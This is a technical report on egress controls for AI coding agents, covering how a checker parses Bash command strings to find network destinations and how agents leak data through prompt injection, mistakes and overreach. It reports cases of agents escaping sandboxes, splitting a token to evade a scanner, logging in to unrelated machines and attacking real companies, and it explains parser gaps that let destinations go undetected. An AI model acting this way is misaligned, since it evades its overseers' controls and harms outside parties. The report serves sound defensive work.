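# Finding Network Destinations and SSH Hosts in AI Agents' Shell Commands to Control Outbound Access

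## What an egress check on shell commands decides

Egress is network traffic that leaves a machine or a network. An egress check on shell commands is a security control for AI agents. It works out which outside machines a command would contact and compares them with an egress policy, the rules on which outside machines a process may contact.

The agents in this report are language models with access to tools. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI carry out requests written in ordinary language, largely by writing commands for a shell, the program that reads text commands and starts other programs. The text an agent passes to the shell is the command string. One string may run a test suite, and the next may install a package from a public registry or copy files to a server. Unless something restricts them, these commands run with all the access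 of the person who started the agent, including their files, keys and network.

An agent can send data to the wrong place by mistake or because of prompt injection. Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a comment in a source file, that steers the agent as if it were an instruction. GitHub says it limits Copilot's internet access with a firewall by default because either cause could lead to exfiltration, the movement of private data to a place its owner did not approve. The model's own good behaviour is therefore a poor way to enforce the policy. In Claude Code, the program around the model enforces the permission rules, and Anthropic points out that instructions in a prompt affect what the model attempts but not what the program allows.

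Most policies start from an allowlist, a list of the hosts that commands may contact. For any other host, the check refuses the connection or asks a person whether to allow it. OpenAI says the network policy for its own use of Codex allows the destinations it expects, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

### From the command string to the network

A host is a machine on a network, and a command refers to it by a name such as status.example.org or by a numerical address. A port is a number that selects one service on that host, by convention 443 for encrypted web traffic and 22 for SSH. SSH, short for Secure Shell, is a protocol for logging in to a remote machine and running commands over an encrypted connection. It can also carry other programs' traffic. A destination is a host with its port and protocol. The policy needs all three because a company may want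 to let an agent read a server's web pages but not log in to the server.

Suppose that an agent has finished building a program. It has to copy the result to a server and then report the build as done. It writes:

```
rsync -az -e "ssh -J bastion.example.com" ./out/ deploy@gpu01:/srv/app/ ; curl -fsS "https://status.example.org/done?build=$BUILD"
```

The string leads to three destinations:

- bastion.example.com, over SSH. This is a jump host, an SSH server through which a client reaches a further SSH server.
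- gpu01, over SSH by way of bastion.example.com. The files go to this machine.
- status.example.org, over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol. The report goes here.

The shell processes the string first. GNU's *3.1.1 Shell Operation*, part of the manual for the widely used shell Bash, describes how the shell breaks the string into words and operators, groups them into commands, performs expansions, sets up any redirections and then executes the commands. Here the semicolon separates two commands. The first runs rsync, which copies files, and the second runs curl, which fetches web addresses. The quotation marks around `ssh -J bastion.example.com` make it a single argument for rsync, so the shell does not treat ssh as a command.

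In a step called expansion, the shell replaces variables, patterns and nested commands with their values. It replaces `$BUILD` with its value, for example 4127, before curl starts. That value cannot change the host because the variable comes after the question mark in the address, but a variable in the host's position could change it.

A single colon after a host name, as in `gpu01:/srv/app/`, makes rsync contact that machine through a remote-shell program. The `-e` option names the program, here ssh, and rsync starts it. With the `-J` option, according to OpenBSD's manual page *ssh*, ssh connects first to the jump host and sets up a forwarded connection to the final host from there. The agent's machine therefore opens a connection to bastion.example.com, which opens one to gpu01. When rsync ends, whether or not the copy worked, the shell starts curl, which opens a connection to status.example.org.

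### Checking the text and checking the connection

A policy can take effect at two points along this path. The first is before the shell receives the string, when a command gate reads the text and allows the command, refuses it or asks a person. The second is when a running program tries to open a connection. An egress proxy commonly applies the policy there. It is a relay that makes outbound connections on behalf of other programs and can refuse them by host. The operating system enforces a boundary around the command, called a sandbox, that leaves the proxy as the only way out.

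For the running example, the two checks have different material to work on:

| Part of the example | What the text shows | What connections from the agent's machine show |
|---|---|---|
| bastion.example.com | The name, inside an argument to rsync | An SSH connection to this host |
| gpu01 | A short name, which SSH configuration may map to another | Nothing, since the jump host opens this connection |
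| status.example.org | The full web address | An HTTPS connection to this host |
| The build number | The variable's name | Encrypted data |

A check on a command's text can refuse the command before rsync copies any files, and it can examine the whole command, including gpu01. But a command's effects also depend on much that is not in its text. GitHub documents a simple text check in Copilot CLI. For a curated list of networking commands, such as curl and wget, the tool searches the text for web addresses with regular expressions (patterns for matching text) and by default asks for approval of each one. GitHub warns that the search does not detect addresses in files, configuration or environment variables that a command reads, and that it may miss disguised addresses. In the running example, any search for web addresses would find status.example.org but neither SSH host, because rsync's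 notation has no `https://` in it. Other text checks identify only the program's name. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification*, a draft, describes a lightweight parser that extracts the command names from a chained string for a permission handler. Such a parser would return rsync and curl from the running example, but no destinations.

Better parsing recovers the two SSH hosts, but it does not help with `make deploy`, where the hosts are in a makefile, or with a script that the agent wrote a minute earlier. Rsync can also take its ssh command, including the jump host, from the environment variable `RSYNC_RSH` instead of the `-e` option, and none of that command then appears in the text.

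A check on the connection doesn't have this problem with `make deploy`. According to Anthropic's documentation of Claude Code's sandbox, permission decisions depend on the command string and, in some modes, on a classifier's judgement. The operating system, by contrast, enforces the sandbox boundary on the running process, even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests. The destination rules in OpenAI's Codex likewise cover the scripts, programs and subprocesses that a command starts. A connection check can also involve the user. In the sandbox design that Anthropic describes in *Beyond permission prompts*, the proxy handles user confirmation when a process requests a new domain.

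The connection check still has gaps, several of which appear in the running example. The connection to gpu01 starts on another machine, outside the proxy's reach, so an allowlist entry for bastion.example.com in effect gives the agent access to whatever its account there can reach. The check also comes late, because the proxy can refuse status.example.org only after rsync has copied the files. And it usually checks the host but not the content. Docker says the filtering proxy in its agent sandbox compares the host in each request with the policy and does not inspect the traffic.

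An egress check limits where a command can send data but does little to limit what data it sends. Neither check reveals the build number, because the command text contains only the variable's name and the data sent over the connection is encrypted. If BUILD held a password, both checks would still pass the command as long as status.example.org was on the allowlist. Anthropic accordingly warns that any arrangement with network egress can still leak data the agent can read.

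Either check may cover only part of the agent. GitHub's firewall for Copilot applies only to processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, not to MCP servers, the helper programs that give an agent more tools. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but its built-in web tools follow permission rules instead.

A lecture at UT Austin says any permission system must settle both what the agent can touch and when it must ask. In some products the two are independent. VS Code's *Use tools with agents* notes that approving a command does not expand its sandbox access, so a person can approve the entire running example and the connection can still fail. Claude Code links the two more closely, because a rule that allows a command by its text also approves retrying that command outside the sandbox, where the network limits no longer apply. A developer who writes such a rule to avoid prompts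 is also deciding about network access, perhaps unintentionally.

### Four uses for a list of destinations

A program that reads the running example should return its three destinations. A tool can then log the list, show it to a person, refuse the command because of it, or open the network to the listed hosts for that one command.

These uses tolerate different errors. The list may omit a destination that the command contacts. Here, bastion.example.com is the one likely to be missed, since it sits inside a quoted argument. The list may also include a destination that the command never contacts. If the agent appends `echo "see https://docs.example.org"` to the string, a careless search will list docs.example.org, although `echo` only prints text. Finally, a destination may be undecided, which means the checker can detect that it may exist but cannot determine it from the text, as in `curl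 "https://$HOST/"`.

**Logging** is the use where errors matter least. No action waits on the list, so an error only makes the record less useful, and an auditor can correct it against the connections. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* logs every network request with its allow or deny decision for audits of agent behaviour. A list drawn from the command text can add hosts such as gpu01, which a log made at the connection would not contain. When GitHub's Copilot firewall blocks a request, it combines both kinds of record in a warning that shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A log needs an explicit entry for undecided destinations, because a blank would look like a command that doesn't use the network.

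**Asking a person** means showing them the list of destinations in a prompt. A needless question about docs.example.org takes only a few seconds to answer, but a steady run of them trains people to approve without reading, and the UT Austin lecture places prompt fatigue at this part of the design. A missing host does more harm. Someone who sees only gpu01 and status.example.org will approve a connection to bastion.example.com without having considered it. Undecided destinations are easiest to handle here, since the person may well know what `$HOST` holds. Answers can also outlast the command. The editor Zed saves "always" approvals in the user's settings file, and Claude Code offers approval for the session or permanently, so an approval based on one misleading prompt can apply to many later commands.

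**Refusing** commands automatically removes the person who might have caught an extraction error. A gate with an allowlist passes a command only if every extracted destination is on the allowlist. If extraction misses bastion.example.com, the gate doesn't check it, and the command can reach that host unless a later check blocks the connection. An extra host on the extracted list blocks harmless work, but someone will complain about that, while a missed host goes unnoticed. A refusing gate should therefore err towards listing too many hosts, and should refuse or ask when it can't determine a destination.

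**Opening the network for one command** reverses those preferences, because the network stays closed except to the hosts on a list. Claude Code works this way in its auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews actions in place of a person. Claude lists the hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews the list together with the command. If the list is approved, those hosts are open to that command only while it runs. If the command tries a host that is not on the list, the proxy refuses the connection and the result includes the host's name, so Claude can add it and run the command again. In Anthropic's design the agent writes the list, but a parser could extract one from the command text or check the agent's list against that text. A missing host therefore only means a second attempt, while an extra host gives every program in the command string access that none of them needed. For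 example, curl could reach docs.example.org because echo mentioned it. An undecided destination stays closed until someone supplies its name.

Retrying the command can also cause a false report to be sent twice. If the sandbox can carry SSH but the allowlist lacks bastion.example.com, the copy fails. Because the commands are separated by a semicolon, curl still runs and reports build 4127 as done. The status page then shows a deployment that did not happen, and the retry reports it again.

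In Claude Code's own sandbox, the copy would fail even if the host were allowed, because plain ssh and rsync over SSH ignore the proxy settings and cannot connect from inside. Anthropic's remedy for such tools is to exclude the command from the sandbox, which gives it the user's full access. Of the two checks, only the one on the command's text would then still apply to bastion.example.com and gpu01.

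## How agents leak data through open outbound access

A command that runs outside the sandbox can read the user's files and has open network access. Developers routinely run commands this way without leaking anything. For data to leak, something must also lead the agent to send the wrong data or contact the wrong host.

### What a leak requires

An agent leaks data when it can read private data, something steers or misleads it, and it can send the data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a narrower version of these conditions, limited to deliberate attacks that steer the agent through prompt injection. Removing any one condition prevents the leak, but some are much easier to remove than others.

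An agent can leak only the private data it can read. A coding agent needs source code but rarely needs the developer's cloud keys, so the developer can keep those out of its reach. This reduces the harm from a leak but doesn't make one less likely. It also doesn't protect private data that the agent can find elsewhere over an open network. In several incidents in 2026, agents broke into companies after starting in test environments that held nothing from those companies.

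Steering is the hardest condition to remove. A model receives the user's request and the text of a fetched page as one sequence, and it cannot reliably tell which instructions come from the user. Warnings and filters make injected text succeed less often, but an attacker can reword a request until one version works. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. Limiting the agent to trusted material keeps out most attackers, though the agent can still make mistakes with it.

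Blocking outbound access stops a leak whatever caused it. Willison lists more than a dozen products that researchers had shown to leak data through prompt injection, and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. In the cloud version of Codex, setup scripts run with full internet access, but the agent that runs after them has none by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. The agent can use the packages that the scripts installed but cannot download more. A user who allows some hosts so that it can do so brings back some of the risk, because data can also leak through allowed hosts.

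### Injected instructions, mistakes and overreach

OpenAI's documentation gives a typical example of prompt injection. A user asks Codex to fix a bug reported on GitHub, and the report includes a command that supposedly reproduces the bug. When Codex runs the command, it sends the latest commit (a recorded set of changes to the code) to an outside server. Running a command from a bug report is ordinary debugging, so the request does not stand out.

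An agent can also leak data without being attacked, for example when a user asks it to push changes and it pushes them to the wrong remote. In Git, a version control program, a remote is a short name for another copy of the repository. A developer's working copy may have one remote for the company's private repository and another for the public project the company's code is based on. If the agent picks the wrong name and the developer's account can write there, the push publishes the company's changes.

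Finally, an agent can exceed its authority while pursuing the task its user gave it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model working on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Its user told it to post results only to Slack, but it got around its sandbox and posted them publicly on GitHub, as the contest's instructions said to do. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method. The contest's instructions affected the model much as an injection would, although nobody wrote them to deceive it.

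These causes call for different controls. An attacker needs the data sent somewhere they can read it, so an allowlist of familiar hosts blocks many injected requests. A mistaken push often goes to a host the agent uses every day, which the allowlist permits. An agent that overreaches may respond to a refused connection by looking for another route. OpenAI's model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, where earlier models had given up.

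### Routes out of the machine

Web requests can carry data in the address, the headers or the body. Codex lets users restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods that normally retrieve information. This blocks ordinary uploads but not data in the address. Data can also leave without a shell command. Willison points out that loading an image or offering the user a link to click can send it. Willison also reports a 2025 demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor, in which a poisoned web page led Google's coding tool Antigravity to collect credentials and send them out through its browser.

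Name lookups can leak data before any connection opens. To reach a host by name, a program first asks a domain name system (DNS) server for the host's numerical address. If that server has no stored answer, it passes the query on to a server responsible for the domain. The name in the query can contain data, which may already have leaked by the time a proxy refuses the connection.

When an agent pushes to a version control repository, it can send earlier commits as well as the current files, so a password that someone deleted last week may still leak through the history. The push command often contains only the remote's short name, while the address is in the repository's configuration. An agent can also leak data by posting it in issues or pull requests (proposed code changes) on hosting services such as GitHub, where anyone can read them if the repository is public.

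Publishing a package uploads code to a registry, where other people's machines can download it and then run it. Some registries accept uploads on the same host that serves downloads. An allowlist entry that a developer added for installs may therefore also let an agent publish packages, if the agent has an account or can create one.

SSH can send out files and command output, and it can also give an agent access to machines unrelated to its task. When OpenAI replayed earlier tasks with new safeguards around its long-running model, the model found that a resource was missing and logged in over SSH to its owner's other running machines. OpenAI says the model had no good reason to do so, but rates the episode low-severity. It describes only unneeded access, with no data leaving.

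### Why limits on volume miss credentials

Operators can reduce the risk from open outbound access by limiting how much data can leave in a given time. In 2025 Anthropic described preliminary controls of this kind for the systems that hold its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Because weights are large, a low enough limit makes them slow to copy, which gives security staff time to notice the unusual traffic and block it.

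Suppose the limit is 1,000 bytes per second. A 100-gigabyte file of weights would take about three years to send, while a 40-character credential would take 0.04 seconds. A stricter limit doesn't help, because an encrypted web request sends hundreds of bytes before any content, so any limit that lets one request through also lets a credential through. An attacker can then use the credential from another machine to copy a whole database, and none of that traffic crosses the agent's network.

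Scanners that search outgoing data for credentials can miss one that leaves in pieces. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of "sharding", an attack that splits a fake key into four-character fragments and sends each in its own request, where it can pass for routine usage data. A model may also split a credential without an attacker's prompting. After a scanner blocked a command containing an access token, OpenAI's long-running model broke the token into two parts and stated in its reasoning that it did so to keep the scanner from recognising it.

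Lan and colleagues found that the first request exposed sensitive data in 96.7% of runs with the whole key and 26.3% with the split key. They report a lower figure, 15.8%, for the first three requests with the split key. This cannot be right under their own definition, because counting more requests cannot lower the share of runs that exposed data. The 73% drop they report for the first request is therefore best read as a rough indication.

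### Experiments on data leakage

The same paper contains the most detailed measurement of leakage. Lan and colleagues asked an agent running on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, to summarise a web page that contained hidden instructions. They put a fake secret directly in the model's input. They varied where the instructions appeared on the page, whether the agent reached the page through redirects, and whether the secret was sent whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times and recorded the requests that reached the attacker's server.

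The agent sent a request to that server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of the successful attacks, its answer to the user looked harmless, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed them. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server. Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. Attacks that sent it whole led the agent to send a request in at least 96.7% of runs in every combination, compared with 60% to 90% for attacks that split it. Those rates count any request, so they don't measure how often all the pieces arrived.

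In a further test, they added defences to one of the combinations that had always succeeded, with 30 runs for each defence:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
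| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist gives the clearest result, because the agent tried to send the data every time and the allowlist stopped it every time. But the test was easy because Lan and colleagues chose an attacker's domain that was plainly outside the allowlist, and they warn that real attackers can use compromised sites or redirects on trusted ones. The two content filters had little or nothing to block, so their zeros are weaker evidence of how well they work.

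The setup also favoured the attacker because the secret was already in the model's context and the model had almost no standing instructions. The tests covered only web requests, not DNS. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably, but they did not test any.

Results for other models suggest that training helps, but unevenly. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports tests of six models on the 16 banking tasks in *AgentDojo*, a collection of simulated tasks for tool-using agents, with four versions of an injected request. A request for the user's password alone failed on every model except Llama 4. Success rates rose significantly when the request also asked for an account balance or a home address. A model that refuses a request for a secret alone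 may therefore still reveal it when the request also asks for other data.

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot by putting malicious instructions into the rule files that tell a coding assistant how to work on a project. The study gave the assistants normal programming tasks and recorded the commands that ran. Across 314 malicious instructions, success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The attacks included searches for credentials and attempts to gain access as well as exfiltration, so these rates don't measure leaks alone.

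*AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports lower rates for newer combinations of agent and model. Injected instructions succeeded in 23.3% of cases against Codex with GPT-5.4 and in 16.7% against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code also completed only 36.7% of its legitimate tasks under attack, compared with 70% for Codex, which may have given it fewer occasions to obey an attacker. These figures again cover injection in general. They seem to conflict with the idea that stronger models are more exposed, but the attacks differ too much from those of Lan and colleagues to settle the question.

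The definition of a leak also varies between experiments. *The Framing Gap* (2026) uses simulated tools that never open a connection, and counts a leak if the model requests a transfer of the secret to an untrusted host or puts the secret in its reply. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) counts a leak only if the attacker's server logs the expected traffic, and separately records whether the agent noticed or reported the attack. A working egress proxy would lower the leak rate in the second test but not in the first. Evaluating an egress check requires both the number of leaks the model attempts and the number that get past the controls around it.

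### Incidents at AI laboratories in 2026

According to OpenAI's technical report, in May 2026 some of its agents used exposed access tokens to create a repository without authorisation on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. No data theft was reported. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, from which they took credentials, private data and four private code repositories. OpenAI's data leaked too, when a key that signed administrators' credentials for its internal package service ended up on an external site.

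METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they had made, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. METR did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

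Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three more cases, all in tests where the model was supposed to attack a fictional target:

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional one, extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, and it exfiltrated a security company's credentials.
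- An internal research model gained unauthorised access to a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real, and Anthropic reports no removal of data.

Overreach describes the OpenAI agents well, since METR found that they joined the attack though they recognised it was outside their tasks. The Anthropic cases are partly mistakes. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the network open, and the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. But Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real.

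None of the laboratories reports that checking command text would have stopped these agents. The OpenAI agents gained outside access through flaws in a package service they were allowed to use, so their commands could name an approved host while the service made the outside connection. Anthropic intended its tests to have no internet access, but nothing on the network enforced that policy. Anthropic says that validating every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

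## Splitting a command string into the programs it will run

A check on command text does little against an agent that breaks out through an approved service, but it can stop a mistaken copy or push before any data moves. For that it needs the command's destinations, and each program has its own notation for them. `curl` takes a web address, while `ssh` takes a bare host name that looks like any other word. The checker therefore has to find the programs in a string before it can find the hosts. It works in four steps:

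1. Parse the string into a syntax tree, a structured account of its commands and operators.
2. List every simple command in the tree. A simple command is one program with its arguments, such as `ssh web1 uptime`, which asks the machine web1 how long it has been running.
3. Unwrap any program that runs another program, and list the inner one too.
4. Mark each word of each command as literal, partly known or unknown.

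The checker splits the string without running any part of it. It also lists commands that may not run. In `ssh web1 uptime || ssh web2 uptime`, the shell runs the second command only if the first fails, but both belong on the list.

### How Bash reads a command

The checker has to parse the command string the same way as the shell that will run it. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) examined eight coding agents and found that all of them pass the approved text to a system shell. Seven use either Bash or the system's `/bin/sh`. The rules below are for Bash.

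Bash first divides the text into words and operators. According to GNU, the quoting rules determine which characters have a special meaning. In `echo "one; two"`, the semicolon is ordinary text. Without the quotes, it would end the command, and Bash would look for a program called `two`. A `#` at the start of a word begins a comment, and Bash ignores the rest of the line.

The Bash Reference Manual's *Simple Commands* defines a simple command as a sequence of words that ends at a control operator, such as a semicolon, a line break, `&&`, `||`, `&` or `|`. The `|` operator forms a pipeline by sending one command's output to the next command's input. In `tar -cz out | ssh gpu01 "cat > out.tgz"`, tar never uses the network, but ssh sends its output to gpu01. A checker that looked only at the first command in a pipeline would miss the connection.

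Bash groups the words into commands before it expands variables and nested commands, so a variable's value cannot add a command to the string. If BUILD in the running example held `4127; date`, curl would receive the semicolon as part of the web address, and Bash would not run `date`.

The table follows the order in GNU's *Shell Expansions*. Bash performs the tilde, variable, arithmetic and nested-command expansions together, from left to right.

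| Expansion | Example | What the checker needs to work it out | Can it change the number of words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brace | `web{1,2}` | Only the text | Yes |
| Tilde | `~/out` | The user's home directory | No |
| Variable | `$h` | The variable's value | Rarely, as with `"$@"` |
| Arithmetic | `$((8000+80))` | Any variables in the sum | No |
| Nested command | `$(cat host.txt)` | The command's output | No |
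| Word splitting | `$h` without quotes | The variable's value | Yes |
| Filename | `*.txt` | The directory's contents | Yes |
| Quote removal | `"web1"` | Only the text | No |

The number of words matters because many programs recognise a host by its position. Bash turns `ssh web{1,2} uptime` into `ssh web1 web2 uptime`. ssh then connects only to web1 and asks it to run a program called `web2`, although the original command looks as if it contacts two machines. Word splitting can also change the number of words. If `h` holds `-p 2222 web1`, then `ssh $h uptime` gives ssh an option, a port and a host, while `ssh "$h" uptime` passes the whole value of `h` as one argument.

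An unquoted variable can also expand to nothing, in which case Bash drops it and takes the first remaining word as the command name. Some scripts contain lines like `$DRY ssh web1 uptime`, so that a user can set DRY to `echo` and see the command without running it. If DRY is empty, the same line runs ssh. A checker that doesn't know the value of DRY cannot tell which program will run.

A nested command runs before the command that contains it, and Bash inserts its output into that command. Single quotes prevent this, but double quotes don't. In `echo "$(ssh web1 uptime)"`, echo only prints, but ssh contacts web1. The checker has to list both, and it marks echo's argument as unknown because it depends on ssh's output.

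A redirection connects a command's input or output to a file. It can appear anywhere in a simple command, so the program in `> log.txt ssh web1 uptime` is still ssh. Redirections can also reach the network. According to GNU, if the file name is `/dev/tcp/host/port` or `/dev/udp/host/port`, Bash tries to open a TCP or UDP connection to that host and port. In `echo done > /dev/tcp/status.example.org/8080`, Bash opens the connection and echo only writes to it.

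Bash performs redirections even when a command contains nothing else, according to GNU. A checker that looks for network programs would find none in such a command, so it has to examine redirections separately. It also has to know which shell will run the text. According to ShellCheck, a tool that finds errors in shell scripts, Bash and ksh support the network names under `/dev/tcp` and `/dev/udp`, but dash, a smaller shell, does not. On a system where `/bin/sh` is dash, the same text refers to an ordinary file that doesn't exist.

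### What regular expressions, tokenizers and parsers return

Tools for reading a command string differ in how much of this grammar they recover. This harmless string writes a note to a file and then asks a web service whether it is working:

```
echo "see https://docs.example.org" > note.txt && curl -fsS "https://$HOST/health"
```

It has one destination, an HTTPS connection to whatever host HOST contains.

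| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Regular expression `https?://[A-Za-z0-9.-]+` | `https://docs.example.org` |
| Tokenizer (shell-quote) | A flat list: `echo`, `see https://docs.example.org`, operator `>`, `note.txt`, operator `&&`, `curl`, `-fsS`, `https:///health` |
| Syntax-tree parser (bashlex, tree-sitter-bash) | Two commands joined by `&&`. The first is `echo` with one argument and a redirection to `note.txt`. The second is `curl` with `-fsS` and an argument made of `https://`, the variable HOST and `/health` |

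The regular expression returns the documentation address that echo prints but misses the one that curl contacts, because it doesn't accept `$` in a host. A looser pattern would also find `https://$HOST/health`, but it would still return the documentation address because it doesn't connect addresses to programs.

A tokenizer splits text into words and operators without building a tree. The JavaScript library *shell-quote* handles the quotation marks correctly here and marks each operator. According to its documentation, it also replaces undefined variables with empty text, so curl's address loses its host but still looks like a complete literal word. The calling program can avoid this by supplying a function that returns a marker object for each unknown variable, which shell-quote then includes in its list of words and operators.

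Because the list is flat, the calling program must also end the first command at `&&` and recognise that `note.txt` belongs to the redirection, not to `echo`'s arguments. Nested commands are harder to handle because *shell-quote* does not interpret them.

A syntax tree keeps these relations. The Python library *bashlex*, largely a direct translation of Bash's own parser, builds a complete tree without executing anything. Its documentation uses the example `true && cat <(echo $(echo foo))`, which contains four simple commands: `true`, `cat` and two uses of `echo`, one inside the other. A checker can find all four by visiting every node of the tree.

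Tree-sitter-bash is a Bash grammar for Tree-sitter, a parsing system designed for code editors. According to Li, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and Codex parse commands with Tree-sitter. Roo Code uses shell-quote with some rewriting of its own, Cline uses regular expressions, and Continue has a hand-written parser.

A tree is a better starting point, but it can still be wrong because Bash's grammar changes. The latest release of the *bashlex* library dates from January 2023, according to its piwheels page. Bash 5.3, released in 2025, added another notation for nested commands, which a parser that old was not written to recognise. *Rable*, a newer parser in Rust, aims at full compatibility with Bash 5.3. It reimplements Parable, an earlier parser that comes with 1,604 tests. Parable's developer validated its output against Bash's own parser.

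Current parsers also contain errors. Li found one in tree-sitter-bash that hides a second command from Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI. The parser reports no error to the checker in such a case. One precaution is to accept only a small part of the grammar. Codex, for example, accepts only commands made of plain words and joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` and `|`.

### Wrappers and nested shells

A wrapper is a program whose arguments name another program to run. In `env BUILD=4127 timeout 60 curl https://status.example.org/`, env sets a variable and starts timeout, which starts curl and stops it if it is still running after 60 seconds. A checker that read only the first word would find env and miss curl, which makes the network connection.

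To unwrap a command, the checker has to identify which arguments belong to the wrapper. For `timeout`, that is usually a duration, but options can come first, as in `timeout -k 5 60 curl …`. A checker that always took the word after the first number as the program would report a program called `60`. If the wrapper has an option the checker doesn't recognise, the checker can't reliably locate the start of the inner command, so it should report the command as undecided.

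Some wrappers, such as `xargs`, build commands from input data. For example, `xargs -I{} ssh {} uptime < hosts.txt` runs ssh once for each line of `hosts.txt`. The command string shows that ssh will run but not which hosts it will contact, because those are listed in the file. ShellPlan, a command gate that Li proposes, unwraps `env`, `timeout` and `command` but refers `xargs` commands to a person. It also refers shell and Python commands to a person, since they can run arbitrary code.

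A nested shell receives a second command string as an argument. For `bash -c 'ssh web1 uptime'`, the checker repeats all four steps on the quoted text. Single quotes make this easy because the outer shell passes the text on unchanged. In `bash -c "ssh $h uptime"`, the outer shell inserts the value of `h` before the inner shell parses the string, so a semicolon in that value would start a new command. If the checker can't determine the value of `h`, it has to treat the whole inner string as undecided, not just the host. The same applies to `eval`, which makes Bash parse text a second time.

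Commands can also reach a nested shell through a here-document, a block of lines in the command string that Bash passes to a program as input. The block starts after a marker such as `<<EOF` and ends at a line containing only `EOF`. If any part of the marker word is in quotation marks, Bash passes the lines on unchanged. Otherwise, it first expands variables and runs nested commands in those lines, even when the receiving program only stores text. If the receiving program is a shell, it runs the lines as commands whether or not the marker word is quoted, so the checker has to parse them too.

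Even an ordinary program name may run something other than that program. *Command Search and Execution*, from an old edition of the Bash manual, explains that Bash looks for a function with that name first, then a shell builtin, and then a file in the directories listed in `PATH`. If a string contains `deploy() { ssh "$1" uptime; }; deploy web1`, the checker has to record the function and go through its body with `web1` as the first argument. If the string changes `PATH`, `curl` may run a different program, so the checker can no longer rely on its usual rules for curl.

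The checker can parse a script such as `./deploy.sh` in much the same way as a command string, following calls to other scripts up to some limit. But another process could change the file after the check. If an earlier command in the same string creates the file, the checker has nothing to read yet. For a Python program, a shell parser can identify only the file that Python will run, and reading that file requires a different parser.

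### Following values through the string

The checker now has a list of programs, but some of their arguments may still contain variables. It marks a word as literal if it can determine the exact text the program will receive. `https://$HOST/health` is partly known, and `$HOST` alone is unknown. The checker should also record whether each variable is quoted, because an unquoted variable may expand to several words or none.

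Many variables get their values in the same string, so the checker can follow them. Consider this loop:

```
for h in web1 web2; do ssh $h uptime; done
```

Both words after `in` are literal, so the checker runs through the loop's body once with each as the value of `h`. This gives two simple commands, `ssh web1 uptime` and `ssh web2 uptime`, in which every word is literal. A checker that did not follow values would report one ssh command with an unknown host, and a person would have to identify hosts that are already written in the command string.

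This works only if the checker applies assignments when Bash does. In `h=web1; h=web2 ssh $h uptime`, ssh connects to web1 because Bash expands `$h` before it processes `h=web2`. According to *Simple Command Expansion* in the Bash Reference Manual, Bash sets aside any assignments in front of a command name, expands the other words, and then processes the assignments, which affect the environment of the program it starts.

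Conditionals require the checker to keep more than one possible value for a variable. If one branch of an `if` sets `h` to web1 and the other sets it to web2, a later `ssh $h uptime` could contact either host, so the checker lists both. Several such variables in one command can produce thousands of combinations, so a practical checker sets a limit and reports any command that exceeds it as undecided.

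Literal values run out in four common places:

- **Files.** In `for h in $(cat hosts.txt)`, the hosts are in a file. The checker could read it, with the same risk as for scripts that the contents change before the command runs.
- **The environment.** Nothing in the running example sets BUILD. The checker can learn its value only if it receives the same environment as the shell.
- **Program output.** After `h=$(./pick-host)`, the value of `h` doesn't exist until the program has run.
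- **Scripts.** `source settings.sh` runs a script inside the current shell, where it can change any variable. Unless the checker can follow the whole script, it has to discard the values it has collected so far.

Bash also allows one variable to stand for another. In an example from GNU's *Shell Parameters*, `declare -n ref=$1` makes `ref` another name for the variable named in the first argument. If that argument is unknown, a later assignment to `ref` could change any variable, so the checker has to discard the variable values it has recorded in this case too.

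A gate can avoid part of this problem by running the command itself. Li's ShellPlan requires a literal program name, expands the remaining words, checks the results again and then starts each program directly without a shell. This lets it check values from the environment or from nested commands. However, ShellPlan supports a smaller grammar than the shell does. Its plans can contain sequences, conditions written with `&&` or `||`, pipelines and nested commands, but not loops, so a person would have to approve the loop over web1 and web2.

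### When the parser fails

Parsing can fail when a quotation mark is unclosed, the string uses syntax the parser doesn't support, or the checker reaches one of its own limits. The worst way to handle a failure is to return an empty list, because that is also the correct result for a command like `ls` that contacts no host. A gate with an allowlist would then have no host to check and would pass the unparsed command.

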